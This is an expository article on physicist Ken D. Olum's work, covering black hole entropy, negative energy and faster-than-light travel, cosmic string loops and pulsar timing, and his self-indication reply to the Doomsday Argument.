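# Ken D. Olum: his work in cosmology and on anthropic reasoning

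## Who is Ken Olum, and what was his path into cosmology?

Ken D. Olum is a theoretical physicist and research professor at Tufts University's Institute of Cosmology. Cosmologists cite him for his work on cosmic strings (hypothetical long, extremely thin concentrations of energy left over from the early universe), on gravitational waves, and on whether physics allows enough negative energy for a time machine. Philosophers mostly know him for his reply to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that our early place among all humans who might ever live makes early extinction much more probable than we thought. His reply is an example of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers and from our place among observers.

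Olum came to physics from mathematics. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Vacuum-Bounded States and the Entropy of Black Hole Evaporation*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford University in 1982. The thesis is dated June 1997, and Olum did the work at the Center for Theoretical Physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His supervisor was Alan Guth, the MIT physicist who pioneered the theory of cosmic inflation. Olum has been at Tufts since 1997, according to *Ken Olum*, a profile on the website of the television series Closer to Truth.

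### The last moments of a black hole

The thesis is about black holes, not inflation, the subject Guth is known for. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole radiates and so loses mass. In his calculation the radiation is purely thermal, which means that the outgoing photons have no correlation with one another or with the matter that formed the hole. Suppose that this matter started in a pure quantum state, the most complete description that quantum mechanics allows. If the hole evaporates entirely and the radiation stays thermal to the end, it leaves a mixed state, a statistical spread over many pure states, and the information about what fell in is lost. Physicists measure the spread by the entropy S = −Tr ρ ln ρ, where ρ is the density matrix that describes the state. The entropy is zero for a pure state.

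Hawking accepted the loss of information. Olum objected that it violates CPT, a basic symmetry of quantum field theory, and may conflict with conservation of energy and causality. He reviewed the known alternatives. The hole might stop shrinking and leave a tiny remnant, or the information might disappear into a "baby universe". Perhaps the radiation only looks thermal and has subtle correlations from the start, a view that some results in string theory had begun to support. Another hope was that a final explosion might release everything the earlier radiation had left out, since by then the hole is so small and hot that an unknown theory of quantum gravity replaces Hawking's calculation.

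Most specialists already doubted this because, by the time unknown physics takes over, the hole has little energy left. Sending out a lot of information with so little energy takes a long time, so the "explosion" would be a long-lived remnant. But Frank Wilczek and Christoph Holzhey had found a model, based on a moving mirror, in which a state of high entropy becomes pure again using arbitrarily little energy. The usual argument also depended on a limit on how much entropy fits into a given region with a given energy. Jacob Bekenstein argued that there is a universal limit of this kind, but William Unruh and Robert Wald disagreed.

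Olum first worked out how big the region is. He trusted Hawking's calculation up to a temperature of 10¹⁵ GeV, about a ten-thousandth of the Planck scale, where quantum gravity must matter. At that temperature, the black hole has a mass of about a hundredth of a gram. If it keeps evaporating at the rate Hawking predicted, whatever it emits from then on lies within a sphere of radius 10⁻²³ cm, with a total energy of about 10¹⁹ erg. The next step is to find how much entropy such a sphere can contain.

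Textbooks give the answer for a gas in a rigid box, but nothing around a vanished black hole resembles a wall. Adding one would also change the physics, because a perfectly reflecting wall adds infinite energy to the ground state. So Olum replaced the wall with a condition on measurements. In Olum (1996), *Entropy of Localized States and Black Hole Evaporation*, the paper behind the thesis, he calls a state "vacuum-bounded" if every measurement made outside the chosen region gives the same result as it would in empty space. In symbols, Tr ρO = ⟨0|O|0⟩ for every operator O built from the fields outside, where |0⟩ is the vacuum. The state inside the region is unrestricted, as long as the average total energy has the given value.

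This confinement is looser than that of a box. In a quantum vacuum, the fields on the two sides of an imaginary boundary are entangled, and the condition fixes only what an outside observer can measure, not how the outside correlates with the inside. A vacuum-bounded state can therefore have more entropy than a gas in a box of the same size and energy, and Olum wanted to know how much more.

### From a chain of oscillators to a bound

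He simplified the problem to one massless field in one dimension and replaced continuous space with a lattice, a row of oscillators in which each pulls on its neighbours. Some oscillators represent the inside region, and the rest represent the outside, with their number taken to infinity. He then looked for the density matrix that has the highest entropy while meeting the vacuum-bounded condition. He proved that there can be at most one such matrix but could not prove that one always exists, although his numerical search always found one.

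The search is feasible despite the infinite outside because, with N oscillators inside, only N independent combinations of outside oscillators can be entangled with them. All other combinations have to stay in their ground state, or an outside measurement would show the difference. That leaves 2N oscillators and N(N + 1) simultaneous nonlinear equations. Olum wrote the program in Lisp, ran it on DEC Alpha workstations with at least 38 decimal digits of precision, and reached about 15 inside oscillators, which means 240 equations.

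Fifteen oscillators are far too few for a black hole. The difficulty depends only on the region's size multiplied by its energy, which is about 10¹³ for the final explosion and was below 1 in a typical run. Olum therefore used the runs to find a pattern rather than a final figure. The waves that fit inside the region had almost evenly spaced wavenumbers, as they do in a rigid box, and the match improved as the energy rose. At an energy of only about 0.09, in units where the region has length 1, the spacing was already even to within a few percent. He assumed that the pattern holds at high energies and did the rest of the calculation by hand.

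Evenly spaced waves are the waves of a rigid box, only of a slightly different length. To find that length Olum used the first oscillator beyond the boundary, which must fluctuate exactly as much as it does in the vacuum. If the equivalent box were too long, the oscillator would fluctuate too strongly. This caps the extra length at

(1 / 2πT) ln(LT),

where L is the length of the region and T the temperature, in units that set the constants of nature to 1. The vacuum-bounded state thus spills over the boundary by about one thermal wavelength, times a slowly growing logarithm. In one dimension a box has entropy (π/3)LT, so the extra length brings extra entropy of at most (1/6) ln(LT). Comparing the two systems at equal energy instead of equal temperature changes this only by terms too small to matter, and for large energies the result is

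S(vacuum-bounded) ≤ S + (1/6) ln S,

where S is the entropy of the rigid box. Take S = 1,000,000. Its natural logarithm is 13.8, a sixth of that is 2.3, and so the looser condition buys about two parts in a million. (The derivation drops terms of order 1, so 2.3 means "a few".)

After dealing with the correction, Olum could use the ordinary box for the black hole. His example is a hole of 10¹⁵ grams that formed in the big bang and would be finishing its evaporation today. Over its life it has radiated an entropy of about 10³⁸, but the final explosion can hold only about 10¹⁰, too little by a factor of 10²⁸. Changing the temperature at which unknown physics sets in would change the second number, but the explosion would still hold too little entropy if the hole started out large enough. Olum concluded that either a black hole leaves a remnant, information is lost, or the radiation was never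 exactly thermal, even early on.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions, which Olum states in the abstract. The first is that evaporation leaves behind something like a vacuum-bounded state, although the real surroundings contain Hawking radiation rather than empty space. The second is that the similarity between vacuum-bounded states and rigid boxes carries over from one dimension to three. Neither seems far-fetched. On a rough estimate, a spill-over layer of the same thickness around the three-dimensional sphere would add less than one percent to its entropy, and the argument has a margin of 28 orders of magnitude. The argument is still not a proof, because the bound depends on a regularity that Olum saw in small numerical runs and assumed for large energies.

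At very low energies, a vacuum-bounded region no longer resembles a box, which surprised Olum. A box permits no wave longer than about its own size, so a cold system without enough energy to excite the longest wave has almost no entropy. A vacuum-bounded region has no wall to exclude longer waves, so it can hold much more entropy than a box with the same energy. Olum conjectured that as the energy goes to zero, the box needed to match the region becomes infinitely long compared with it. His numerical results support this, since the length of the matching box grew almost in proportion as he lowered the temperature. This doesn't affect the black hole case, which involves very high energies.

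### Tufts, Vilenkin and eternal inflation

Olum joined the Tufts Institute of Cosmology in 1997, when it was about eight years old, judging by a twentieth-anniversary conference in September 2009 listed on an older home page. The institute is a small group within the university's physics department and runs a joint seminar with MIT. One of its founders, Allen Everett, was interested in warp drives and time travel. According to Sullivan Funeral Home's obituary, *Allen Everett*, he recruited Alexander Vilenkin and Larry Ford while he was chairman of the department. Ford works on quantum fluctuations and negative energy, a field that Olum also took up.

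Vilenkin had a part in Olum's turn to anthropic reasoning. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Alexander Vilenkin*, he graduated in physics at Kharkov in 1971, emigrated to the United States in 1976, earned his doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1977 and joined Tufts after a year at Case Western Reserve University. His main subjects have been cosmic strings, inflation and quantum cosmology, and Olum has published on the first two. Closer to Truth's *Alexander Vilenkin* credits him with introducing the idea of eternal inflation, which grew out of Guth's theory.

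Guth proposed inflation in the early 1980s to explain what came before the hot fireball of the big bang. Vilenkin explained it to colleagues in a talk covered in The Tufts Daily's *Vilenkin discusses big bang cosmic inflation during deans faculty forum* (2007). The very young universe was in a "false vacuum", a state of space with a high energy density that is not the lowest one possible. Its gravity is repulsive, so space expands faster and faster. Because the energy density does not fall as space grows, every distance keeps doubling at equal intervals. About 123 doublings are enough to stretch the width of an atom to that of the observable universe, and in the theory they take a small fraction of a second. Then the false vacuum decays, its energy turns into hot matter and radiation, and the universe evolves as the standard big bang theory describes.

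An expansion of this kind explains why the universe looks much the same in every direction. It should also leave marks in the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the big bang, and astronomers have observed some of them. According to the Tufts Institute of Cosmology's *Research* page, there is still no detailed model of the physics that drove the expansion.

Inflation becomes eternal because the false vacuum decays at different times in different places, like the atoms in a lump of uranium. Suppose that half of the false vacuum decays in the time it takes distances to double. Doubling every distance multiplies volume by eight, so after the decay there is four times as much false vacuum as before. After ten rounds there is about a million times as much. Inflation ends in one region after another, and each becomes a "pocket universe" like ours, but the false vacuum between them grows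 faster than it decays, so it never runs out. The Tufts Institute of Cosmology regards this as the generic outcome of inflation. If the underlying theory allows many kinds of vacuum, as string theory seems to, the pockets may differ in their physical laws.

In "eternal inflation", "eternal" refers only to the future. Guth, Vilenkin and Arvind Borde proved that an eternally inflating spacetime cannot extend forever into the past, so inflation must have had a beginning. The endless future makes it hard to reason about observers, because in an infinite volume everything that can happen happens infinitely often, and it is no longer clear what it means to call one observation more likely than another.

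Olum is still at Tufts, while Vilenkin and Ford are now emeritus professors. On his older personal page, *Ken Olum*, he listed cosmic strings, cosmic rays, energy conditions (assumptions in general relativity that forbid some kinds of negative energy) and the anthropic principle. On Tufts University's *People* page, he describes his main work as data analysis for NANOGrav, a collaboration that looks for gravitational waves by timing pulsars, the rapidly spinning remnants of dead stars. He puts cosmic strings second, especially their gravitational interactions. He says he has also worked on energy conditions and faster-than-light travel, and he lists the philosophy of anthropic reasoning and its application to eternal inflation last.

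## What has he found about cosmic strings, negative energy and faster-than-light travel?

General relativity on its own does not forbid a warp drive. A theorist can write down any shape of spacetime and use Einstein's equations to work out what matter would produce it. Miguel Alcubierre did this in 1994 for a bubble of distorted space that outruns light travelling outside it, and Serguei Krasnikov later did it for a tube. Both designs need negative energy density, which no ordinary matter has. Olum (1998) proved in *Superluminal travel requires negative energies* that all such designs need it, given a suitable definition of "faster than light".

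### Light rays that have to spread apart

The definition is difficult because even in a warp drive nothing overtakes a light signal on the same route. "Faster" has to mean faster than without the drive, and a curved spacetime often offers no "without" for comparison. Olum's example is a spacetime in which a light ray leaving x = 0 at time 0 follows

x = t / (1 − t²).

The ray reaches a star at x = 1 at t = 0.618, although light should need a time of 1, and it reaches any distance at all before t = 1. This looks like a warp drive, but it is flat, empty space in odd coordinates. With x′ = x(1 − t²) the ordinary metric of special relativity comes back, and the "fixed" star turns out to be rushing towards the Earth. (After t = 0.5 this star would itself have to outrun light. A star at x = 0.5 makes the same point without that flaw, since light reaches it at 0.414 instead of 0.5.)

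If space is flat except in one limited region, the distance between two places outside that region is well defined. For this case, Olum turned a faster-than-light shortcut into a time machine. He considered a signal that crosses the region in a time Δt, less than light would need in flat space. He then took the slab of spacetime between departure and arrival and glued its two faces together with an offset in time, so that a signal reaching the far face at time t + Δt is back at the near face at time t. The signal therefore returns to the moment it left. Frank Tipler and Stephen Hawking had already proved that such a loop in time requires negative energy or a singularity. The gluing adds neither, so a shortcut without singularities must already contain negative energy.

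For spacetimes that are curved everywhere, Olum proposed that a superluminal arrangement must contain a path that is faster than its neighbours. His definition uses two small surfaces, one centred on the starting point A and the other on the destination B, each made of geodesics (the equivalent of straight lines) through its centre. The path is superluminal only if A and B are the only two points on the surfaces that a signal can connect, travelling from the first surface to the second. If the surfaces didn't have to be made of geodesics, the definition would be trivial, because one could bend the second surface until B stuck out towards A. Olum conceded that the condition may be too weak, since a path further away might still be faster.

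The proof follows a bundle of light rays. The best path must itself be a light ray at right angles to both surfaces, since any slack in it would let a signal reach other points. Now send out neighbouring rays from A's surface, parallel to the first. The rate at which the bundle spreads, θ, is zero at the start and then obeys the Raychaudhuri equation:

dθ/dv = −R_ab K^a K^b − 2σ² − ½θ².

Here v marks the position along the ray, K is the ray's direction, and σ measures how the bundle's cross-section is distorted. The first term on the right depends on the matter the ray passes through. The other two are never positive, and neither is the first if matter obeys the weak energy condition, under which no observer measures a negative energy density. Ordinary matter therefore only focuses light. Olum also assumed that the ray meets some matter or tidal force along the way. This makes θ negative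 at B, so the rays are converging when they arrive.

But the best path is ahead of its neighbours. When it reaches B the other rays lag behind, so together they form a front that bulges forward in the middle, and rays at right angles to such a front cannot be converging. So θ would have to be negative and not negative at once. The only escape is negative energy somewhere on the path itself. (The rays cannot cross before B, because a crossing would open a route with time to spare.)

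Olum's result goes further than the theorems of Tipler and Hawking, which limit the construction of time machines and allow singularities as an alternative to negative energy. His theorem covers shortcuts that already exist and shows where the negative energy must be. But it doesn't extend to time machines, because where loops in time exist, every point lies in the future of every other and the two surfaces can't be drawn. *Weak energy condition violation and superluminal travel*, which calls the result "Olum's theorem", proposes extending it to time machines as the next step and notes the same obstacle.

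Olum left open the possibility of faster-than-light travel because quantum fields violate the weak energy condition. In the Casimir effect, for example, the vacuum between two parallel metal plates a distance d apart has an energy density of −π²/(720d⁴), in units that set the constants of nature to 1. A light ray that crosses the gap at the centre gets slightly ahead of neighbouring rays, which satisfies Olum's definition of superluminal travel. He doubted that this was real superluminal travel, because the calculation leaves out the mass of the plates and of whatever holds them apart, and a ray that avoids the apparatus might arrive first.

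### Adding up the energy along a whole ray

Quantum fields can have negative energy because physicists count energy from the level of the fluctuating vacuum, and plates or special states of light can push the fluctuations in one place below that level. So no useful condition can demand positive energy at every point. A weaker condition allows negative stretches as long as positive ones make up for them. The averaged null energy condition requires that

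∫ T_ab k^a k^b dλ ≥ 0

along a complete light ray, from the infinite past to the infinite future, where T_ab describes the energy and pressure of matter and k is the direction of the ray. Olum and Noah Graham, a physicist at Middlebury College, checked cases in flat space where the condition seemed likely to fail, such as a ray passing through a hole in a Casimir plate. It held.

The condition does fail elsewhere. Graham and Olum (2007), in *Achronal averaged null energy condition*, discuss two known violations. One occurs in a space that closes on itself in one direction, like the surface of a cylinder. Its vacuum has negative energy for much the same reason as the gap between the plates, and a light ray can circle it forever without meeting any positive energy. The other occurs in the space around a black hole.

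Graham and Olum therefore required the condition only for achronal rays, an idea they credit to Robert Wald and Ulvi Yurtsever. A ray is achronal if nothing slower than light can get from one of its points to another. The circling ray is not achronal, because someone who stays put will meet it again on its next lap. No complete ray around a black hole is achronal either. The restriction has little effect on proofs against wormholes and time machines, because they use rays that are the fastest route somewhere or that form the edge of a region cut off from signals, and such rays are already achronal.

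Their other restriction is self-consistency. The energy in the integral must be the total energy of matter and quantum fields, and it must produce the curvature of the spacetime those fields are in. Otherwise a theorist could choose a strange spacetime and place a field in it. Matt Visser had pointed out that enlarging or shrinking a spacetime changes the quantum energy in an unexpected way, and that enough rescaling can make the integral negative. But the required factor has more than a thousand digits. A spacetime enlarged that much has far too little quantum energy to cause its own curvature, and the theory does not apply to one shrunk that much.

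Olum soon had a better reason for this restriction. In *Averaged null energy condition violation in a conformally flat spacetime* (2009), he and Douglas Urban found a violation in a spacetime that is flat apart from a change of scale from point to point. A change of scale does not affect which events light can connect, so every light ray there is achronal, as in flat space. Requiring achronality is therefore not enough to guarantee that the condition holds.

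Graham and Olum conjectured that, with both restrictions, the condition holds whenever curvature is well below the Planck scale. *Achronal averaged null energy condition for extremal horizons and (A)dS* (2020) calls this the "most refined version" of the averaged condition. If the conjecture is true, no wormhole joins two otherwise separate flat regions, and nobody can build a time machine within a finite region of space. A wormhole that leads back into its own region could still exist if traveling through it takes longer than going around.

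The conjecture also does not rule out the kind of superluminal travel considered in Olum's 1998 theorem. The theorem concerns a ray with a beginning and an end, while the averaged condition covers only complete rays. Graham and Olum give the example of a ray that starts at a distance z₀ from a mirror and heads straight away from it. For a simple quantum field, the integrand at distance z from the mirror is −1/(16π²z⁴), so the total is negative and its magnitude grows without limit as z₀ shrinks. Physicists would need a further principle to forbid faster-than-light signals between two given places.

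### What Kontou and Olum proved

Olum, Christopher Fewster and Michael Pfenning had proved the averaged null energy condition for a ray that stays inside a tube of flat space. Eleni-Alexandra Kontou, whose doctoral work Olum supervised at Tufts, extended the result to curved space with him. An earlier paper of theirs relied on an unproven conjecture, and Kontou and Olum's *Proof of the averaged null energy condition in a classical curved spacetime* (2015) removed the need for it. A separate paper, *Proving the Achronal Averaged Null Energy Condition from the Generalized Second Law* (2009), starts instead from the law that the entropy of black holes and their surroundings never decreases.

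Kontou and Olum use a quantum inequality, which limits how negative the average energy can be along part of a slower-than-light path. They suppose that the integral is negative on a light ray and on all its neighbours, then draw a long, thin parallelogram around the ray and add up the energy inside it in two ways. When they slice it into light rays, their supposition makes the total more negative than a certain amount. When they slice it into the paths of observers moving at almost the speed of light, the quantum inequality limits how negative the total can be. As the observers' speed approaches that of light, their Doppler factor δ grows without bound. The amount from the light rays then shrinks like δ^(−α), and the limit shrinks faster, like δ^(2α−1), where α is any fixed number between 0 and 1/3. With α = 1/4 and δ = 10,000, the factors are 0.1 and 0.01. At high enough speed the total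 would have to be more negative than the inequality allows, which is a contradiction.

The theorem covers the simplest quantum field, a massless scalar field that does not interact with anything near the ray and has no special coupling to curvature. The ray must be achronal, and the curvature around it must be smooth and bounded. That curvature must also come from matter that obeys the null energy condition, the pointwise rule for light rays. The calculation includes only first-order effects of curvature. It also treats the quantum field as a disturbance too small to reshape the spacetime, so it does not prove the full self-consistent conjecture.

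Kontou and Olum list the possibilities that remain open. A quantum field might generate enough negative energy to create the background it needs, though they had earlier argued against this on dimensional grounds. One field might produce a background in which a second field violates the condition, but they think this is unlikely. They did not study fields with spin, such as the electromagnetic field, but expect them to behave the same way. Scalar fields with a direct coupling to curvature are the hardest case, since they can violate the condition even without quantum effects. They do so only at Planck-scale field values, where the effective strength of gravity changes sign, and Kontou and Olum consider that unphysical. It was still an open question whether a self-consistent version of the condition holds for these fields.

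### Counting loops of cosmic string

The cosmic strings Olum studies may not exist either, but telescopes can look for them. They could have formed in a phase transition as the early universe cooled, or they could be fundamental strings that the universe's expansion stretched to astronomical length. The key quantity is a string's tension μ, which is also its energy per unit length. Physicists multiply it by Newton's constant G and quote the result, Gμ, as a pure number. A string with Gμ = 10⁻¹⁰ has a mass of about 10¹⁷ kilograms per metre.

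Strings have no ends, so each is either infinite or a closed loop. When two strings cross, they exchange partners, and when a string crosses itself, it pinches off a loop. The loop oscillates under its own tension, emits gravitational waves and shrinks. It radiates energy at a rate of ΓGμ², with Γ about 50 whatever the loop's size, so a loop of length l lasts about l/(ΓGμ). At Gμ = 10⁻¹⁰, a loop one light-year long lasts about 200 million years. Loop production also keeps strings from dominating the energy of the universe. The network settles into "scaling", in which it looks the same at all times relative to the horizon, the distance light could have travelled since the beginning of the universe.

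Predicting the waves requires knowing how many loops there are of each size, and simulations had given conflicting results. The earliest produced large loops. Later ones produced mostly loops as small as the computer could resolve, which suggested that in nature only gravity would set a minimum size. In *Large parallel cosmic string simulations*, Blanco-Pillado, Olum and Shlaer (2011) suspected that these tiny loops were left over from the artificial starting conditions and would fade if a simulation ran long enough.

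Their program represents strings as chains of straight segments that move by the Nambu–Goto equations, which treat a string as infinitely thin. It removes any loop that has oscillated three times without hitting anything. The simulated space wraps around on itself, and a run must stop before signals can travel all the way around, so longer runs need a bigger box. They therefore cut spacetime into blocks whose boundaries move at the speed of light. Signals can cross such a boundary in only one direction, so each processor can process its block alone once it has the data from earlier blocks. The largest runs held 14 billion segments at once and produced about 10 billion loops, and the project used 27 years of processor time. In the radiation era, the early period when radiation dominated the universe, the runs covered a 251-fold growth of the horizon (in coordinates that expand with space),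 compared with an effective factor of 20 in Olum's previous simulation.

The tiny loops did fade, and a lasting population took their place, with sizes peaking sharply at about one-twentieth of the horizon and a broad tail of smaller loops. In the matter era, which followed the radiation era, this population accounted for about 75% of the energy going into loops by the end of the runs. In the radiation era, the leftover loops still dominated when the runs stopped, so the claim that the loops would eventually scale was an extrapolation.

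Blanco-Pillado, Olum and Shlaer (2013), in *The number of cosmic string loops*, showed that the gap hardly matters. Tiny loops form at nearly the speed of light, and the expansion of the universe soon takes away most of their energy. Loops that are small today are mostly old ones, which formed when the horizon was small and strings were much denser. For the radiation era they found that the number of loops of size α, as a fraction of the horizon, is close to

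n(α) = 0.52 / (α + ΓGμ/2)^(5/2)

for α below 0.05, and zero above. The formula counts loops per horizon volume and per unit of α. There are more and more loops towards small sizes until α reaches about ΓGμ, where loops evaporate.

In *Cosmic string loop distribution on all length scales and at any redshift* (2010), Larissa Lorenz, Christophe Ringeval and Mairi Sakellariadou had derived a far larger number of tiny loops than Olum's formula gives. They started from an earlier simulation by Ringeval, Sakellariadou and François Bouchet, in which the number of loops rose towards smaller sizes as a power law, with an exponent of about 2.6 in the radiation era, compared with 2.5 in Olum's formula. They extended this rise down to the scale at which gravitational waves smooth out the strings.

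The difference between an exponent of 2.5 and one of 2.6 changes how loops must form. An exponent of 2.5 results from large loops that formed long ago. Anything steeper requires enormous numbers of tiny loops to form continually, and their energy has to come from the long strings. Blanco-Pillado, Olum and Wachter (2019) calculated in *Energy-conservation constraints on cosmic string loop production and distribution functions* that long strings in the radiation era can supply an energy flow of 6.7 in the paper's units. With Gμ = 10⁻⁷, the rival model requires about 2,000. With a more realistic 10⁻¹¹, it exceeds the supply by a factor of 600,000.

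They also rejected the defence that gravity cuts off the smallest loops. The simulation behind the model contains no gravity but must still conserve energy, so the steep rise has to end somewhere, and one cannot assume that it continues down to the scale where gravity acts. The energy argument is hard to refute, but it does not show that the simulation itself was wrong, because the simulation's error bars include 2.5, as Blanco-Pillado and colleagues acknowledge. If the value is 2.5, however, the simulation does not support the extra loops. Gravitational-wave researchers still test both models.

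### Pulsars and the limit on string tension

Olum's main current project, NANOGrav, looks for these waves by timing millisecond pulsars, whose radio pulses reach the Earth hundreds of times a second at very regular intervals. A gravitational wave that stretches or squeezes the space in between makes the pulses arrive slightly late or early. One pulsar isn't enough to identify a wave, since gas between the stars or irregular rotation can have the same effect. But a background of waves from all directions correlates the delays of different pulsars, and the correlation between any two depends on the angle between them in the sky, in a known pattern called the Hellings–Downs curve. The observations take a long time because the waves have periods of years.

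In 2023 NANOGrav reported evidence for the pattern in 15 years of data from 67 pulsars, in a paper Olum co-authored. Agarwal, Agazie and colleagues (2026), again including Olum, reanalysed the data in *The NANOGrav 15 yr Data Set* with better models of the interference from gas and the solar wind. The data now favour the pattern over unrelated noise by a factor of 1,571, about eight times the earlier factor. By the other common measure, the result is 3.3 sigma, below the 5 sigma that physicists require for a discovery.

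The leading explanation for the signal is pairs of supermassive black holes orbiting each other in distant galaxies, but cosmic strings can fit it too. If strings produce all of it, Agarwal and colleagues find a best-fit value for Gμ of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Their new noise models and their use of the Hellings–Downs pattern to pick out the signal each lower the estimate, together by a third. The fit uses Blanco-Pillado and Olum's simulations of the waves each loop emits. In *More accurate gravitational wave backgrounds from cosmic strings*, Wachter, Olum and Blanco-Pillado (2024) have since calculated how loops change shape as they radiate. Accounting for these changes lowers the predicted background by between a few percent and about 30%.

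A good fit is only weak evidence for cosmic strings when black holes also fit the data. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Band Constraints on Cosmic Strings*, compared a model with black holes alone to one that adds strings with a population of large loops, the kind Olum's simulations produce. The Bayes factor was 1.00, so the NANOGrav data neither support adding strings nor rule them out. *Discriminating Between Models of the Nanohertz Gravitational-Wave Background with Pulsar Timing Arrays* (2025) likewise concludes that strings are possible but not the favoured explanation.

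The data do set an upper limit. For large loops, Zhang and colleagues obtain Gμ < 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ from NANOGrav combined with the ground-based detectors LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA. In 2013 Olum's group's limit was 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, about twenty times higher. For models with many small loops, the ground-based detectors alone lower the limit to between 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Strings that light would be far too faint for pulsar timing to detect, so if the rival loop count were right, strings could not be the source of NANOGrav's signal. Sakellariadou is a co-author of this analysis.

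The limit for large loops is uncertain because it depends on how many kinks, or sharp corners, a typical loop has. Zhang and colleagues found that varying the number from 1 to 100 changes the limit by about a factor of 100. The limit also holds only if loops lose their energy mainly to gravitational waves. Strings that carry strong electric currents lose much of their energy in other ways, and *Constraining Gravitational Waves from Superconducting Cosmic Strings* (2026) gives a weaker limit for them, about 10⁻⁸.

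## How did he come to the Doomsday Argument, and how does his answer work?

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) thanks Vilenkin for getting him interested in the problem. Vilenkin had proposed a "principle of mediocrity" in 1995, by which a civilization should reason as if it were picked at random from all civilizations. Olum points out that the Doomsday Argument applies essentially the same idea to individual people. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published his paper in 2002.

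The argument was then about twenty years old. According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989.

### From 10% to 99% and back

About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose only two futures are possible, a short one in which 200 billion people ever live and a long one in which 200 trillion do. After thinking about wars, asteroids and other dangers, you give the short future a probability of 10%. This is your prior, the probability you assign before taking new evidence into account. The new evidence is your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which is around the 60 billionth.

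The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the principle behind the next step and named it the self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member, here all humans who ever live. The chance of having any particular rank is then one in 200 billion if the future is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long. Your rank is 1,000 times more probable in the short future, and Bayes's rule gives

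P(short | rank) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 0.99.

So the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is about 99%. The short future is more likely whenever its prior is above about 0.1%.

The result is dramatic partly because only two totals are allowed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz instead starts with equal probability for every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After the update, each total has a probability inversely proportional to its size, but there are so many large totals that together they keep most of the probability. The chance of a total below 200 trillion is then only about 4%. Schwarz's prior is very optimistic, and that chance was practically zero before the update. The update still causes an enormous shift towards doom, but the final probability depends on the prior.

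Olum accepts SSA and adds a second principle, which Bostrom named the self-indication assumption (SIA): your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. A long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so you had 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. Before you consider your birth rank, your existence therefore lowers the probability of the short future from 10% to about one in 9,000. Your rank then favours the short future by a factor of 1,000 and brings it back to exactly 10%. For any hypothesis with a total of N people,

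P(hypothesis | rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × prior = prior.

The total cancels out for any number of hypotheses, as long as each hypothesis gives a total large enough to include your rank.

Others had used this answer before Olum. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, a 2003 reply to Olum, Bostrom and Ćirković trace it to Dennis Dieks in 1992. They credit Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page with showing in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and say that Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock apparently found this independently. In their view, Olum's contribution was an attempt to answer the objections to SIA.

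### God's coin toss

SIA needs a justification other than that it cancels an unwelcome conclusion. Olum's case for it starts from a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had used against it. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, find that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how the coin landed.

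Leslie and Bostrom begin at 50% for heads because the coin is fair. A low room number is certain after heads but has a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so seeing one raises their estimate for heads to 99%. Olum begins at 99% for tails because tails puts a hundred times as many people in rooms, and the low number lowers this to 50%. All three agree that if God created both groups without tossing a coin, you would probably be in the large group until you saw your low number, which would make both groups equally likely. They disagree only about whether people who might have existed count in the same way as people who do.

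Olum recast the puzzle as a laboratory experiment with a very large pool of volunteers, each alone in a waiting room. Under the random protocol, the experimenter tosses a coin, draws ten volunteers by lot for heads or a thousand for tails, and puts each in a numbered room. If you are drawn, you should think tails 99% likely, then return to 50% if your room number is low. Under the guaranteed protocol, the experimenter always includes you, along with nine or 999 others. You learn nothing about the coin from taking part, so you start at 50%, and a low number raises the probability of heads to 99%. The answer to the puzzle depends on which protocol God's coin toss resembles.

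Olum chose the random protocol because it is the only one in which all participants can reason the same way. An experimenter can guarantee a place to at most ten people, because there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If a thousand people are in rooms, at least 990 of them had no guarantee. To apply the guaranteed protocol to yourself, you have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin landed, and that most of the others were created only by luck.

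This is a good argument against the guaranteed protocol, but a critic can reject both because volunteers in a waiting room already exist and unborn people do not. Bostrom and Ćirković see no reason why the mere fact of existing should favour a large population. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, accepts a pool of possible people and defends Olum's answer for a single civilization, but argues that the doomsday conclusion returns if there are many civilizations. More radically, *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that probabilities about which observer you are have the objectivity that scientific arguments require. If that is right, the doomsday shift has no force and does not need to be cancelled.

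### What follows without SIA

With his other arguments, Olum tries to show that rejecting SIA has strange results. Suppose that a coin toss produces ten billion people on tails and n people on heads. If n is zero, the coin must have landed tails, because you exist. If possible people count like actual ones, the probability of heads is n/(n + 10¹⁰), which falls smoothly to zero as n does and is about one in ten billion for n = 1. On Leslie and Bostrom's view, the probability is 50% for every n of 1 or more, but drops suddenly to zero at n = 0.

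Quantum mechanics causes a different problem. Suppose a quantum event determines how the coin lands. In the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen, so both groups exist, and supporters of the Doomsday Argument agree that it does not apply. If only one outcome happens, the argument does apply. The probability of human extinction would then depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, even though the physical processes that might kill us are the same in each.

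Bostrom and Ćirković welcome some of this, because it might allow an empirical test of competing interpretations. They imagine a history A with ten billion observers and a history B with 10⁵⁰ observers but a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. If just one history is real, you should expect to be in A. If both are real, almost all observers live in B, so finding yourself there would be strong evidence for many worlds. Their reply is coherent and weakens Olum's claim that ambiguous predictions count against a method, but it is less helpful against his example of a disaster on Earth.

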